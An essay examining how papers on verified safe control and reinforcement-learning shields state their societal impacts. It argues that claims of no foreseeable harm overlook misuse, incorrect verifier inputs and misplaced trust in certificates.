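NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, has authors complete a checklist that covers their paper's possible effects on society. Four papers on safe or certified control provide examples of how researchers respond, but they do not show how common each answer is.

In their 2024 paper on neural controllers, Teuber and colleagues answer "No" when asked whether they discuss both positive and negative impacts. They explain that the work is foundational and they see no potential for negative impacts "directly stemming from this work". They expect benefits, including fewer catastrophic failures and more "(warranted) trust in infrastructure". Brogat-Motte and colleagues likewise see "no direct negative societal impacts" in their method for learning a machine's dynamics safely.

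In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) study *shields*, programs that block a learning agent's action if a model of the world gives it too high a risk of breaking a safety rule. Their software explains the shield's decisions with small decision trees. In one example, a vehicle is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. If the vehicle keeps its speed, it will be at position 5 after the next step, and from there even braking will not prevent a collision. The shield therefore allows only braking.

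Rieder and colleagues foresee no negative impacts or uses, and support this by noting that the research involved no human participants. That is relevant to whether the experiments hurt anyone, but not to what people later do with the results.

Cheng and colleagues warn that someone might apply their method to "high-stakes systems without sufficient verification". Their own results show how this could happen. On several tasks, their controller stayed safe from all 20 starting states they tried. If those states were a random sample, this result shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the success rate is above about 86 per cent. For a simulated F-16, they estimate that the certificate's decrease condition fails in 2.4 per cent of the state space.

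Cheng and colleagues describe the danger of a machine doing something its user did not intend. They do not mention users who intend harm, although the F-16 is a fighter aircraft. They suggest more research on verification and robustness as a remedy, so even here they treat verification as part of the solution and not as a possible source of harm.

### The missing premise

Žikelić and colleagues' reasoning can be set out in three premises:

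1. Verification aims to prevent undesirable behaviour.
2. This work serves that aim.
3. Work that serves that aim has no foreseeable harms.

It follows that the paper has no harms to report. Premise 3 does not appear in the paper, but the argument needs it because the other premises give a reason to expect benefits but do not establish whether there are harms.

### Undesirable to whom?

In the theorem, undesirable behaviour means entering the unsafe set, which the software's user chooses. Brogat-Motte and colleagues give an example from finance, where safety could mean keeping a portfolio's value above a critical threshold. This is what the portfolio's owner wants, but if the controller protects the portfolio by selling quickly in a falling market, it can push prices down further and increase other investors' losses. The unsafe set doesn't include those losses, so the controller still meets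 its specification.

The user also decides how much risk is acceptable. Žikelić and colleagues call p a "tolerable probability threshold" without saying who has to tolerate it. Brogat-Motte and colleagues tested their method with limits of 10, 30 and 50 per cent on the probability of being unsafe at any one moment, and with no limit. Under the 50 per cent limit, a machine counts as safe even if it has an even chance of being in an unsafe state at every moment. A delivery drone company might choose a very different limit from a family living under the drones' route, and normally only the company chooses.

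The argument therefore relies on two meanings of "undesirable". If the word means "in the set that the user entered", premises 1 and 2 are true, but premise 3 is false, because an attacker can enter a set too. If it means "bad for the people affected", premise 3 is more plausible, but premise 2 may fail, because the mathematics does not ensure that the user's set matches those people's interests.

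### Good aims and actual effects

The evidence for premise 2 is strong when the specification is good. Teuber and colleagues' airship network had flown for 30,000 steps without a crash before verification showed that unlikely gusts could make it unsafe.

They also found that a cruise controller chose unsafe actions for about 3 per cent of its inputs, and that these led to crashes. They trained it further, starting about 13 per cent of the runs in the states where it had failed. After two rounds, they could prove the new network safe except at very small distances from the car ahead, where an emergency brake could take over. Without verification, they might have considered both controllers ready for use.

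But a good aim doesn't rule out harmful effects. A new drug can have side effects even though it is meant to heal.

The appendix to Rieder and colleagues' paper reports a similar case, a motorway simulation in which the vehicle crashed a small number of times even though a shield was active. They attribute the crashes to an inaccurate model of the world. On a real road, the same kind of error could injure someone, and the explanations could increase the danger. Suppose the model assumes a dry road and the road is wet. The decision tree would still present braking as the safe action and give a clear reason, although the vehicle could no longer stop in time. A driver convinced by the explanation might be slower to steer away.

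Safety research is especially likely to create misplaced trust as a side effect, because people have little reason to relax around a machine that nobody has called safe. Teuber and colleagues come close to acknowledging this when they write "(warranted) trust", since "warranted" would be unnecessary if a proof could never lead to unwarranted trust.

### What the researchers could reply

Žikelić and colleagues could reply that they never called their work harmless. They wrote only that they were "not aware" of any harm, which is true if they had not thought of any.

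This reply defends the sentence as a report but not as an argument. A report that researchers found no harms is useful evidence if they say what they looked for. Žikelić and colleagues instead give the field's aim as their reason, and anyone can know that aim without having looked for harm. Verification researchers would not accept such reasoning about a controller, because an engineer who has run no tests can truthfully say that there are no known crashes.

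Teuber and colleagues and Brogat-Motte and colleagues exclude only *direct* harms, but most of the benefits are indirect too. A theorem can prevent an accident only after somebody writes a specification, builds a machine and puts it into service. Teuber and colleagues count the prevention of catastrophic failures as a benefit although it depends on all these steps, so their statement should also include harms that depend on them.

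A better defence is that the methods are far from practical use. Žikelić and colleagues tested theirs on three small simulated tasks, and their best guarantees were between 90 and 97 per cent. The expected harm from such a paper may be close to zero, but its expected benefit is small for the same reason. Their introduction still cites self-driving cars and other safety-critical applications as motivation. A paper can reasonably discuss distant effects or leave them all out, but leaving out only the bad ones is misleading.

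The 2025 NeurIPS guidelines also give some support to researchers who develop general methods. (Žikelić and colleagues published at AAAI, so the NeurIPS rules did not apply to them, but those rules are a useful standard.) The guidelines accept that many papers are foundational, and expect authors to point out a harm if there is "a direct path to any negative applications". In the guidelines' example, researchers who improve the quality of generative models may have reason to mention deepfakes, but those with a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks need not, even though it could help people train deepfake models faster.

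A method for finding certificates resembles the generic algorithm when the concern is weapons, because an attacker would still have to do most of the work. The exemption is much less convincing when the concern is misplaced trust. The method outputs a claim that a machine will succeed with at least a certain probability, and people can cause harm by reading too much into that claim, even if nobody adapts the method.

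### Three questions for one paper

Under the same guidelines, authors should consider harm from a technology that works correctly, from incorrect results during intended use, and from misuse. The paper by Žikelić and colleagues contains enough detail to assess all three.

A certificate can be correct and still not cover harm to the people most at risk. The paper's introduction gives the example of a self-driving car that must reach its destination without leaving the permitted lanes. The car can do this and still hit a pedestrian crossing one of those lanes, because the specification does not mention pedestrians. Even for harms the specification covers, the best certificate for the obstacle-avoidance task allows almost one run in ten to fail.

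A verifier can give an incorrect result if its input is wrong. Žikelić and colleagues assume that the user provides L_f, the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, which the verifier uses to calculate its margin. In the earlier lane-keeping example, L_f was 1 and the margin on the finer grid was 0.125. If the car responded twice as strongly, the same formula would require a margin of 0.2. With a margin of only 0.125, the verifier could accept a certificate that fails between grid points, and the software would still report a guarantee.

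Specialists can also overlook false assumptions. The cruise-control proof by Teuber and colleagues relied on the car braking at exactly its maximum rate, as Teuber and others pointed out a year later.

Someone could deliberately misuse the method just by changing the target set and the unsafe set. Žikelić and colleagues also promise to publish their code, which can improve a controller as well as certify it. Accidental misuse seems more likely, though. A company might certify a controller, retrain it to save energy, and keep advertising the probability certified before the retraining.

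These answers follow from the paper's example specification, a number the user has to enter, and what the software can do, so none of them requires a forecast about society.

### What happened when NeurIPS required statements

In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact. The following year, it replaced the statement with a checklist.

Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos analysed a sample of the 2020 statements in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021). The statements differed in how positive, specific and certain they were about consequences. Their subjects included bias, privacy, labour and the environment, and some recommended ways to reduce harm.

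Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all of that year's papers, about 1,900 in total. In *AI Ethics Statements*, published in 2022, they concluded that such a requirement needs the right incentives, clear guidance and open discussion. Both studies cover machine learning in general, so they do not show how often verification researchers deny harm.

The checklist still gives authors little incentive to be open about harm. NeurIPS promises in its guidance on limitations to instruct reviewers not to penalise honesty. The guidance on broader impacts contains no such promise, so authors may worry that reviewers will mark a paper down for admitting a risk. Denying harm is also very easy. Rieder et al. and Brogat-Motte et al. both answer "Yes" when asked whether they discuss positive and negative impacts, then report in a single sentence that they see no negative ones.

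### Critch's argument

Andrew Critch, a co-author of *ARCHES*, rejects the idea behind premise 3. In his 2024 essay *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, he argues that whether technical research helps humanity always depends on who applies it and how, even in AI safety and alignment. One of his reasons is that solving the safety problems that delay a product lets the company release it sooner, which may be good or bad depending on the product and the society that receives it. He wants technical researchers to form an explicit picture of how people will use their ideas.

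An experiment by Rieder and colleagues shows the same effect on a very small scale. An agent had to cross a simulated frozen lake without falling into a hole, and each move had a 5 per cent chance of sending it in the wrong direction. The agent learned to stay near its starting point, away from the holes, until it was trained with a shield, when it learned to reach the goal. Because the shield worked, the agent went past holes that it had previously avoided. Rieder and colleagues note that the random slips make complete safety impossible in this setting. Whether the crossing is worth the risk depends on the benefit of reaching the goal and on who would be harmed by a failure.

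Critch's argument seems to apply to everything. For example, arithmetic helps people to build bombs, but nobody expects arithmetic teachers to write impact statements. This is a fair reason not to demand a long analysis of every theorem. It does not support premise 3, under which safety research is an exception, because Critch only has to show that safety research is not an exception.

The effects of research may depend on society and still be good almost everywhere. For example, a cruise controller that causes fewer collisions is an improvement in nearly any country. But we know this from how people use cruise control, not from the aim of the research, so such cases support Critch's advice to think about use.

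The strongest practical objection is that mathematicians are not trained to predict social effects. If conferences make them try, they may produce speculation or stock phrases, and they might better spend the time on another theorem. This is a good reason for conferences to ask for little. Few control theorists could predict how certificates will affect an arms race, but they can easily write down what their unsafe set leaves out, and they are better placed to do so than anyone else.

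### A more accurate statement

NeurIPS also invites authors to suggest ways of reducing harm, such as restricted release or monitoring for misuse. In the pseudocode of Žikelić and colleagues, a successful search returns "Reach-avoid guarantee with probability p". A simpler measure than restriction or monitoring for such certificates would be to print the model and the sets next to that probability. This could be done with almost no extra work and would make it harder for people to quote the number alone.

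Žikelić and colleagues' sentence about impacts is 40 words long. An accurate statement for a paper like theirs needs about four times as many:

> This method can help engineers find and repair unsafe controllers before deploying them. We have tested it only in simulation, on three tasks with two state variables each. Our best guarantees still allow failure in 3 to 10 per cent of runs, which is too often for a machine that could injure people. They hold only if the user's model of the machine and its disturbances is correct, and they cover only the harms that the user includes in the unsafe set. A guarantee quoted without its model and unsafe set can make a machine seem safer than it is, so we ask users to report them together. The method also works for harmful targets. We consider this risk small at present, but it will grow if the method becomes practical for drones or vehicles. We have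 not studied whether certificates change how much people trust machines or how widely they use them.
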